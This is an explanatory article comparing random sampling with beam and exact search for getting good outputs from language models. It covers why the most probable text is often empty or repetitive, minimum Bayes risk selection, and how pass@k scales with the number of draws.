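# Sampling versus search for finding high-quality outputs from language models

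## What are sampling and search, and what counts as a high-quality output?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To generate text, software such as a chatbot picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The rule for picking tokens, usually called the decoding method, is separate from the model. The same model and prompt can produce a sensible response with one decoding method and a useless one with another.

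Sampling and search both use extra computation to try to get a better response from a language model than the first one it produces. Sampling here means drawing many complete responses at random and keeping the best. Search means building responses piece by piece, scoring the unfinished ones and dropping those that look poor. The two overlap, since many search methods get their candidates by sampling. But they use computation differently, and search needs a scorer that can judge unfinished responses, while sampling only needs one that can judge complete responses. Which method works better depends a good deal on what "best" means.

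### The probability of a response

Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text from a fixed model, start from the standard factorisation. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Every factor is at most 1, so adding tokens can't increase the product, and a response can't be more probable than any partial response it begins with. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Because these products become so small, software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying.

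### Drawing at random

The simplest way to sample is to draw a token from the model's next-token probabilities, append it to the text, and repeat with the updated probabilities until reaching an end marker or a length limit. Because the model defines a response's probability as the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, this is equivalent to drawing a whole response from the model's distribution over responses.

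Temperature changes how adventurous the draws are. Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw number $u_i$ for each token $i$, its logit. With temperature $\tau$ the sampler uses

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, these become roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.5$, and roughly 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19 at $\tau = 2$. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, and as $\tau$ rises, the probabilities of all tokens approach the same value.

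Truncation removes unlikely tokens outright. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) explain why in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together carry too much probability. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from them. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With the three tokens above, $p = 0.9$ keeps two of them and $p = 0.95$ keeps all three. The size of the nucleus depends on the context. It may hold a single token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "She bought a", so no fixed k suits both.

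### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, with no randomness. Beam search generalises it by carrying several partial responses forward in parallel. The number it carries is the beam width, k (a different k from the one in top-k sampling). The procedure is:

1. Start with the prompt as the only partial response.
2. Extend every partial response by every possible next token.
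3. Score each extension by its probability so far, keep the k highest and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the surviving responses are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With width 1 this is greedy decoding. A tree with two levels is enough to show how the methods differ.

| First token | Its probability | Probability of its best continuation | Probability of the full response |
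|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Any other | 0.1 in total | at most 1 | at most 0.10 |

Greedy decoding picks A, which has probability 0.5, over B, which has probability 0.4, and can then reach a response of probability at most 0.20. Beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, compares their continuations and returns the most probable response in the tree, which has probability 0.36. Independent draws at temperature 1 produce that response 36% of the time, so five draws include it at least once with probability $1 - 0.64^5 \approx 0.89$. A selection step must then pick it out of the five, which is easy here because it is the response with the highest probability under the model.

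Greedy decoding can miss more probable continuations on real prompts too. In the tutorial *Beyond Decoding* (2024), Finlayson, Schoelkopf and Welleck continue "Taylor Swift is a" greedily and get "former contestant on", which has a probability of 0.0004. The continuation "singer, song" has a higher probability, 0.0007, even though its first token is less probable.

Beam search can fail in the same way. Suppose the first token is now A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.35 or C with probability 0.25. Only one continuation can follow C, while A and B each spread their probability evenly over ten continuations. The most probable response begins with C and has probability 0.25, but a beam of width 2 drops C at the first step and ends with a response of probability 0.04. Five plain draws would include the C response with probability 0.76. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time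 Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, stress that no later step can bring back a discarded prefix, however accurate its scores are.

### Probable, highly rated or correct

Hardly anyone who uses a language model wants the most probable response for its own sake, although that is the response to find in the trees above. Welleck and colleagues instead start from the user's notion of an acceptable output. A reward function approximates that notion, and the scorer that actually runs approximates the reward function. A scorer is anything that assigns a number to a complete or partial response. In practice, "high-scoring" has three meanings.

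A high-quality output can mean one that is probable under the model, one that a reward model scores highly, or one that a checker has established is right. A reward model is a second model trained to predict human ratings or correctness. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, is a full checker. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, come close, though a wrong program can pass if the tests cover too little. Which of these measures is available depends on the field. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) define quality as an exact match with the known answer in mathematics, suggest the fraction of unit tests passed for code, and fall back on reward models or human preferences for dialogue or summaries.

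He et al. use three separate measures. They prune the beam search by the model's own log-probability and use a reward model to choose among the finished responses. They then evaluate the choice by a true reward that the algorithm has no access to.

Whether to sample or to search has a different answer under each meaning.

Search is better suited than sampling to finding the most probable response. The probability of each prefix is available without extra computation, and no response can be more probable than its prefix, so a search can sometimes rule out a branch with certainty. In the first tree, once the search has found the response with probability 0.36, it can skip every response that starts with a token of probability 0.1. Sampling produces the earlier 100-token response, in which each token has probability 0.9, about once in 38,000 draws, while greedy decoding produces it on the first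 attempt. However, highly probable text is often repetitive or empty, so it is doubtful that anyone should want that response.

A reward model normally rates only complete responses, so it can't be used to prune partial ones. The straightforward method is therefore best-of-N, which draws N responses independently and returns the one with the highest score. Searching during generation requires a scorer for partial responses, such as a process reward model, which is trained to rate single reasoning steps or partial responses. Because reward models are imperfect, drawing more candidates can make the result worse. Suppose a correct response has probability 0.05 and a score of 0.8, a confident wrong one has probability 0.01 and a score of 0.9, and everything else scores lower. Five draws contain the wrong response about 5% of the time, but five hundred almost always contain it, and best-of-N then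 returns it.

With a checker, one correct response is enough, so sampling's chance of success depends on the total probability of all correct responses. A correct solution can have millions of phrasings that are each very improbable but together likely, so sampling can do well even when no single response is probable. It can also find a correct response that a search by probability would discard. Suppose that in the first tree the only correct response begins with A and has probability 0.05. Beam search of width 2 always drops it at the second step, because it keeps only the responses with probabilities 0.36 and 0.20, whereas fifty samples include it with probability 0.92. Search becomes more useful relative to sampling when the checker can also reject partial work, as a proof assistant can.

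No single number covers cases where goals such as accuracy and brevity conflict. In those cases, we look for the Pareto front, the set of outputs that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

### Tokens, steps and drafts

Beam search as described above decides after every token. The same idea works with larger pieces.

| Unit | One move | Typical scorer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
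| Token | Append one token | The model's own probability | Beam search |
| Reasoning step | Append a line of a solution or one step of a proof | Process reward model, or a proof assistant | Step-level beam search |
| Whole draft | Write or rewrite a complete response | Reward model, checker or written criticism | Best-of-N, revision |

In step-level search, the model writes several candidate next steps for each partial solution, usually by sampling, and the search uses a scorer to choose which partial solutions to continue. Welleck and colleagues note two practical advantages. The scorer runs once per step instead of once per token, and the method needs only text from the model, not its full table of next-token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. One variant, best-first search, always extends the highest-scoring partial solution so far, even if that means returning to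 an older one. Another, Monte Carlo tree search, comes from game-playing programs and rates a partial solution by continuing it to the end.

When the unit of search is a whole draft, sampling and search are nearly the same. Best-of-N is a search with a single round, in which no candidate affects any other. Revision is a longer search in which the model receives its earlier drafts, perhaps with an error message or a critique, and writes a new one. The choice of unit determines when a search can stop using computation on a bad candidate. If the second line of a proof contains a mistake, a step-level search can drop that branch immediately, but best-of-N generates the rest of the proof before evaluating it.

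### Counting the cost

A method that generates ten times as much text has ten times as many chances to find a high-quality output, so methods should be compared at the same budget, usually the number of tokens generated. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the rule for the token level. If the prompt has $a$ tokens and the response has $T$, then beam search of width $B$ and $B$ independent draws both require $a + (T-1)B$ token evaluations, provided that the draws share the processing of the prompt. By this rule, the five draws in the first tree gave sampling too large a budget. A beam of width 2 should be compared with two draws, which include the response of probability 0.36 only 59% of the time.

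Token-level beam search can consider many continuations with little computation, because one run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Step-level search lacks this advantage because it must generate every candidate step. By Welleck and colleagues' count, a step-level beam search that keeps $N_b$ partial solutions and tries $N_e$ continuations of each generates about as many tokens as best-of-N when $N_b \times N_e = N$. Token-level search also loses the advantage if the model's probabilities are hidden. An algorithm by He and colleagues for this case estimates the probabilities by drawing N tokens at every surviving prefix, and they count each draw as a query to the model.

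Token counts leave out the compute used by the scorer. For example, if each solution has 500 tokens, split into ten steps of 50, then best-of-64 generates 32,000 tokens, and so does a step-level beam search that keeps 4 partial solutions and tries 16 continuations of each. But best-of-64 calls its scorer 64 times, while the beam search calls its scorer 640 times. Some researchers therefore measure the budget in scorer calls, as *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) does. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), which studies image generation, adds token steps and scorer calls together, counting each as one unit. This is simple, but a call to a large reward model can take far more compute than generating one token with a small model.

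Counting arithmetic operations avoids the problem, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts them for drawing and scoring together. In that paper, a trained scorer that outputs a number directly used only 2.0% as much computation as drawing the 32 solutions it rated. A scorer that writes out its reasoning before each verdict uses much more of the computation budget, which leaves less for drawing candidates.

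Waiting time can rank methods differently again. Independent draws run side by side, Huang and colleagues point out, while beam search has to bring all its branches together at every step before it can go on. Draws have a delay of their own, since a batch finishes only when its longest response does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, make the general point that the method with the lowest token bill need not be the fastest. Huang and colleagues handle the conflict by subtracting both costs from quality,

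$$U = \text{quality} - \lambda_T \cdot \text{tokens} - \lambda_L \cdot \text{waiting time},$$

with weights that the user sets. Someone waiting at a keyboard and someone running a job overnight can reasonably choose different methods for the same problem.

### Measuring many attempts

The standard measure for right-or-wrong tasks is pass@k, also called coverage: the probability that at least one of k draws is correct. If each independent draw on a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives a biased answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw $n \ge k$ programs for each problem, count the $c$ that pass the unit tests, and average

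$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that a random subset of k programs avoids all the correct ones. With 10 programs, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the estimate is 0.78, where the naive formula gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues also read pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k draws. It is therefore a ceiling: best-of-N with an imperfect scorer cannot return a correct response more often than one is present.

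For graded scores, the counterpart of pass@k is best@k, the highest score among k candidates, usually reported as an expected value. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) call it max@k. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it best-of-k and gives an estimator that averages the maximum score over all subsets of size k. For example, four responses with scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 form six pairs, and the average of the six maxima, 0.73, is the estimate of best@2. When the only scores are 0 and 1, best@k equals pass@k. Errors in the scorer also affect best@k, so a high value under a reward model shows only that some response scored highly under that model.

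Both measures rise or stay the same as k grows. If we describe this as a method "converging" on good outputs, we could mean two different things.

The best score converges when the best result found so far approaches the best possible result with more attempts. In the first tree, the chance of having drawn the most probable response is 0.36 after one draw, 0.59 after two and 0.89 after five, although the fifth draw is no better on average than the first.

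The proposals converge when new attempts get better because earlier ones informed them. For example, showing a model which unit test its last program failed can make its next program more likely to pass.

Independent draws can achieve only the first kind, and only if the sampler gives the best response a nonzero probability. In the second tree, top-k sampling with k = 2 removes C at the first step, so no number of draws will produce the response that begins with C. The second kind requires carrying information from one attempt to the next. Repeating the same deterministic beam search doesn't help, because it returns the same response every time.

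## Why is the most probable text often not the best text?

A language model's mode is its single most probable response, and beam search is the usual approximate method for finding it. Most of what researchers know about modes comes from work on machine translation up to about 2020, when beam search was the standard decoding method. Those translation systems are long out of date, but their modes were bad for a mostly arithmetic reason that still applies.

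### The beam search curse

Before neural networks took over, translation systems assembled their output from stored phrases and used beams 100 to 500 wide, with wider beams giving better results. Neural translation systems, which write token by token, produced worse translations beyond a width of about 5 or 10, so their builders kept the beams small. Google used a width of 3 and Facebook a width of 5. In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) traced the problem to the length of the translations.

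They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human reference translations. BLEU multiplies that overlap by a brevity penalty of $e^{1-1/r}$ when the length ratio $r$ (output length divided by reference length) is below 1. At $r = 0.87$ the penalty is 0.86, so the translation loses 14% of its score for being short.

Wider beams shorten translations. A wide beam keeps more candidates, so it is more likely to keep one that ends early. When the search then compares finished candidates, it tends to choose a short one because every extra token lowers the probability. A translation three quarters as long as it should be has almost certainly left something out, so the damage isn't just an artifact of BLEU.

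The repairs change the score that ranks the candidates. Write $S(y)$ for the log-probability of translation $y$ and $|y|$ for its length.

- Length normalisation uses $S(y)/|y|$, the average per token.
- A word reward uses $S(y) + r|y|$, where $r$ is now a bonus per word that someone has to tune.
- BP-Norm, which Yang and colleagues proposed, uses $S(y)/|y|$ plus the logarithm of the brevity penalty. A small network predicts the right length from the source sentence, since no reference is available at that point.

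A two-token translation with probability 0.3 per token has a total probability of 0.09, while a six-token translation with probability 0.6 per token has a total of about 0.047. The short translation ranks first by total probability, but length normalisation reverses the order.

On a Chinese-to-English test set, plain beam search with a width of 5 scored 32.9 BLEU with a length ratio of 0.87. With beams of about 40, length normalisation scored 34.3 BLEU, and BP-Norm scored 36.2 with a length ratio of 0.99. BP-Norm also improved slightly as the width grew from about 15 to 40, so wider search helped again once the score handled length properly.

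### Exact search and the empty translation

The curse left open what lay at the end of the road. Perhaps wide beams were bad only because they were still poor approximations, and the true mode was a fine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found out by computing the mode exactly. Their method combines beam search with depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next:

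1. Run beam search and record the log-probability of its result as a bound.
2. Explore the tree of translations depth-first, trying the end marker before any other token.
3. Abandon a partial translation as soon as its log-probability drops below the bound, since more tokens can only lower it.
4. Whenever a complete translation beats the bound, raise the bound to its score. The best translation left when the tree runs out is the mode.

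They applied this to all 2,169 sentences of the WMT15 English-German test set, from an annual translation competition.

| Decoding method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the highest score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search looked good only because it often missed the most probable output. Even at width 100, it missed that output for 53.6% of sentences, while taking ten times as long as at width 10. Empty outputs became more of a problem as length increased, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable output was almost always empty. The strongest model did better, but its most probable output was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

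Ruling out the empty translation didn't help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many of the most probable ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Fixing the exact length worked far better. On about half of the test set, exact search restricted to the length of the beam search output scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search, and restricting it to the reference length raised this to 37.9. Probability therefore ranked translations of the same length fairly well, but was terrible for comparing translations of different lengths. Length normalisation corrected the lengths, but exact search with it scored only 36.4.

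Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. They found it unsatisfactory that a translation system should depend on just the right amount of search error.

### How a bad text becomes the mode

A model can be good even if its mode, the single most probable output, is terrible. Suppose a translation model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and divides the remaining 0.999 evenly among 10,000 good translations. Each good translation then has a probability of about 0.0001, a tenth of the empty one's. The empty translation is therefore the mode, even though a random sample from the model is a good translation 99.9% of the time.

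This problem is worse for long texts because they have more good variants. A sentence with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 good translations, and one with twenty such places has over a million. The total probability of a good translation is split among all of these variants, so each one can be less probable than the empty text, which has no variants.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, worked out how little noise in the training data this takes. (MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", is the field's name for decoding by looking for the mode.) Let a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples be bad outputs, spread evenly over $m$ different texts, and let the rest be spread evenly over $N$ good texts. A good text is the mode only if

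$$\frac{\epsilon}{m} < \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \epsilon < \frac{m}{m+N}.$$

Suppose the noise in a dataset is spread evenly over 10 bad texts, and the rest of the data evenly over the good ones. If the good texts are 20 translations of a simple sentence, up to a third of the data can be noise before a bad text becomes the most probable. If they are $2^{100}$ possible abstracts for a scientific paper, the limit is about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, and no real dataset is that clean. A model that learned the abstracts' distribution perfectly would have a bad text as its mode (its most probable output), so a bad mode alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong in training.

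The same paper gives an example where the mode is better than a typical sample. Each word in a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelt. A sampled story contains ten mistakes on average and has none with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about once in 38,000 samples. (The paper prints $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelt.) The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for each word. Sampling is vulnerable to noise that takes many forms, such as these mistakes, while searching for the mode is vulnerable to noise that takes few. Truncation and low temperature remove much of the noise that affects sampling.

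Yoshida and colleagues then extended exact search to models with 7 billion parameters and ran it on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base model LLaMA-7B, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The rate probably fell because the fine-tuning data always contained a full response. Guanaco's modes still had other problems, and often copied part of the prompt. Modes tended to be sensible for prompts with a single factual answer and empty for open-ended prompts, as expected from the arithmetic.

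One of their translation examples is a Chinese headline about a bombing. The empty translation has a log-probability of −7.91, or a probability of about 0.0004. The most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", has a log-probability of −9.60, or a probability of about 0.00007. It is a good sentence, but the empty translation is about five times as probable. The most probable outputs of a given length were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence, although the computation required for the search limited this test to 12 tokens.

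Searching for probable text can still work if something else excludes the bad kinds. Yoshida and colleagues did this for LLaMA-7B with a classifier that estimates the probability that the finished response will be acceptable. They added the log of that probability to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the resulting text in 55% of comparisons and ordinary beam search's text in 30%, with the rest ties. However, a reward model had labelled the classifier's training data, so some of the gain may come from favouring text that the reward model scores highly rather than from removing degenerate text.

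### The mode as a rare event

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that researchers had been judging whole distributions by one unrepresentative output. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and randomly sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence.

The distributions were very flat. On held-out text similar to the training data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 draws covered on average between 16% and 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On the separate test sets, they covered 7% to 9% for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For most of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, all 1,000 draws were different.

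With distributions this flat, the mode is a poor indication of what a model usually produces. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 draws for only 5% to 8% of sentences. Empty translations were also rare. At most a third of the sentences in any test set had one among their draws, usually only once. The draws matched human translations fairly well in length and word frequency, whereas beam search outputs were usually too short and matched less closely.

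This answers part of Stahlberg and Byrne's criticism of the models. Much of the problem comes from choosing the most probable output, but the models also give empty translations more probability than a competent translator would.

### Repetition in open-ended text

A source sentence keeps a translation on topic and roughly fixes its length. A story or an article has no source text to constrain it this way, and searching for probable text tends to end in a repeating loop. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it was on average.

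| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain draws | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Beam search found text far more probable than what people wrote, so a better search would not have helped. Wider beams reduced repetition, but mainly by producing shorter text, and at widths of 64 or more the output could end immediately after the prompt. Sampling directly from the model produced text that was less probable than human writing and often incoherent.

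Holtzman and colleagues found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, each repetition raised the probability of the next one, so a method that always follows high probability keeps repeating a phrase once it falls into a loop. They also conjecture that human text could never be the most probable text, because people avoid stating the obvious.

Even without loops, the most probable text differs from a typical one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most probable word has probability 0.45. If that holds at every step, a randomly sampled text of 100 words contains the word about 45 times, while greedy decoding produces it 100 times. Nearly all sampled texts have an average log-probability per token close to the average for the whole distribution. Information theory calls the texts with this property the typical set, and the most probable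 text lies well outside it.

### Why narrow beams worked so well

If the mode is such a bad target, it is odd that beam search served translation so well for years. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, proposed that its errors are useful ones. They start from surprisal, $u_t = -\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$, which is large when a token is improbable. Greedy decoding, they show, is what exact search would return if it maximised

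$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\right)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda$. The added term penalises every token that is much less probable than the best alternative at that step. A version of the formula for sets of candidates gives beam search.

Suppose a model gives an empty translation probability 0.001, a surprisal of 6.9. Suppose also that a good ten-token translation uses the most probable token at each step, each with probability 0.45 and surprisal 0.8. The good translation's total surprisal is 8.0, so the empty one is more probable. But the empty translation's penalty is $(6.9 - 0.8)^2 \approx 37$, while the good translation's is zero. With any $\lambda$ above about 0.03, the good translation scores higher.

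Meister and colleagues connect this with a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly. For example, people often say "the family that you cook for" although "that" is optional, possibly because it keeps the next word from conveying too much information at once. In Meister and colleagues' translation experiments, lower variation in surprisal was associated with higher BLEU. On 1,000 English-French sentences, plain beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500, but with penalties that favour even surprisal it stayed near 36.

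The theorem proves less than it may seem to, since a big enough penalty on every non-greedy choice will obviously produce greedy choices. The experiments are better evidence, but they suggest that avoiding spikes in surprisal may matter more than keeping it even. The two penalties that measured evenness most directly did worst, and the ones that did better also penalized high surprisal. Evenness can't be enough in open-ended text, where a repetitive loop has almost perfectly even surprisal and the surprisal of human writing varies widely.

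### Choosing the response most like the others

Eikema and Aziz's results don't justify returning a single random draw, which averaged 20.5 on METEOR (another measure of similarity to a reference translation) on the English-to-German test set, against 34.9 for beam search. But some draws were good translations. An oracle that picked the draw closest to the reference needed only 5 to 25 draws to beat beam search in most settings, though a practical system has to choose well without the reference.

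Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older idea from speech recognition and translation, lets the draws stand in for the missing reference:

1. Draw a number of responses from the model.
2. Compute how similar each one is to each of the others.
3. Average these similarities for each response.
4. Return the response with the highest average.

In symbols, with draws $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ and a similarity measure $u$, the method returns the candidate $h$ among the draws that maximises

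$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h).$$

This sum includes the comparison of $h$ with itself, which adds about the same amount for every candidate. The average estimates how similar $h$ would be to a random response from the model. If the model's responses generally resemble good ones, the selected candidate should too.

In an example with three draws, the similarity between two responses is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

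| Draw | Probability | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The meeting starts at noon" | 0.01 | – | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| B: "The meeting begins at midday" | 0.01 | 0.43 | – | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| C: "At noon" | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.17 | – | 0.28 |

The most probable response is C, but A scores highest because it has the most in common with the others. An empty fourth sample would score zero because it shares no words with them. Good paraphrases raise each other's scores under this method, whereas they split the probability when the goal is to find the most probable response.

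Searching for the most probable translation is the special case of maximizing expected utility in which the utility $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Eikema and Aziz see no reason to choose translations by exact match, since people don't usually judge them that way.

With 30 draws per sentence and METEOR as the similarity measure, they got these METEOR scores on the test sets:

| Languages paired with English | One random draw | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk |
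|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 |

The method recovers most of the quality that a random draw loses, and it beats beam search where the model is least certain. METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to grade them, which biases the results somewhat in the method's favor. The method also needs many comparisons, 900 for 30 draws.

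### Instruction-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published exact modes for a current chatbot, so nobody knows how often the mode is still an empty output. The recent evidence covers greedy decoding and beam search, and the results vary a lot with the kind of model and task.

Loops have reappeared in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine of these models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some 30-token phrase appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped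 in only 4%. Some ordinary instruction-tuned models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also looped. Others barely did, including Phi-4, although its reasoning version looped in 43% of responses.

Pipis and colleagues explain one type of loop the same way, by how probability is split among the options for a single step. Suppose that in the training data, the correct next step appears 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact appears 30% of the time. A weak model that can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones splits the 0.7 evenly among all five, giving each 0.14. Restating is easy to learn, so it keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the restatement, then faces the same choice at the next step, which produces the loop.

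Raising the temperature removes most loops, but the small models still wrote longer responses than the models they learned from. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct the errors in the probabilities the models learned.

The most probable path can be fine on easy tasks. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found no loss from greedy decoding on a simple problem. Greedy decoding can fall short on harder instructions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) tested models on summaries that had to satisfy several constraints at once. Choosing among 8 samples instead of taking the greedy output raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.64 for LLaMA-3 and from 0.49 to 0.68 for Mixtral-8×22B, but only from 0.30 to 0.35 for the small model Phi-2. The larger models could therefore often produce a compliant summary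 that greedy decoding missed, though comparing eight attempts with one doesn't show that an average sample beats the greedy output.

Beam search has done no better on the newer models. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that choosing tokens by a learned reward beat standard beam search at every width on models tuned to human preferences. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit at any width from a perplexity-guided beam search over reasoning steps.

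## How far does independent sampling get, and how is the best draw picked?

Independent sampling avoids the bad modes described above because it doesn't search for the most probable text. It can still fail, either because no draw is good or because a good draw isn't selected. Drawing more samples steadily raises the chance of having a good response, though more slowly than a simple calculation suggests. It may not improve the chance of picking that response out from the others.

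### One problem

If each independent draw solves a problem with probability $p$, all $k$ draws fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.01$, 100 draws contain one correct response on average, but 37% of the time they contain none, so pass@100 is about 0.63. Reaching 95% requires $0.99^k \le 0.05$, or $k \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, which rounds up to 299 draws. For small $p$, reaching 95% takes roughly $3/p$ draws.

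The failure rate falls exponentially. At $p = 0.01$, every 69 further draws halve it, however many came before.

### Many problems

Benchmarks report an average over problems, and the average behaves quite differently. Here is pass@k for four problems of very different difficulty:

| Draws | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.0001$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
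| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Each problem goes from almost never solved to almost always solved within about two rows of the table, but the number of draws needed differs between problems. The average solve rate rises by roughly 24 points for every tenfold increase in draws.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what shape the average takes in general. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success probabilities across problems. The average failure rate after $k$ draws is

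$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\, dp.$$

When $k$ is large, only problems with tiny $p$ still contribute, so what matters is how many of those there are. Suppose that near zero $f(p) \approx c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means a larger share of very hard problems. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$. Substituting $z = kp$, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) do in *More Bang for the Buck*, gives

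$$\int_0^\infty c\,p^{\alpha-1} e^{-kp}\, dp = c\,k^{-\alpha} \int_0^\infty z^{\alpha-1} e^{-z}\, dz = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

The last integral, $\Gamma(\alpha)$, doesn't depend on $k$, so the failure rate falls as a power of $k$. Roughly, the problems still unsolved after $k$ draws are those with $p$ below $1/k$, and their share of the benchmark is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$.

Halving a failure rate of this kind takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many draws (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *When More Sampling Hurts*). That is a factor of 2 for $\alpha = 1$, 4 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 10 for $\alpha = 0.3$. If 1,000 draws leave 20% of problems unsolved and $\alpha$ is 0.3, reaching 10% takes about 10,000 draws, and reaching 5% takes about 100,000.

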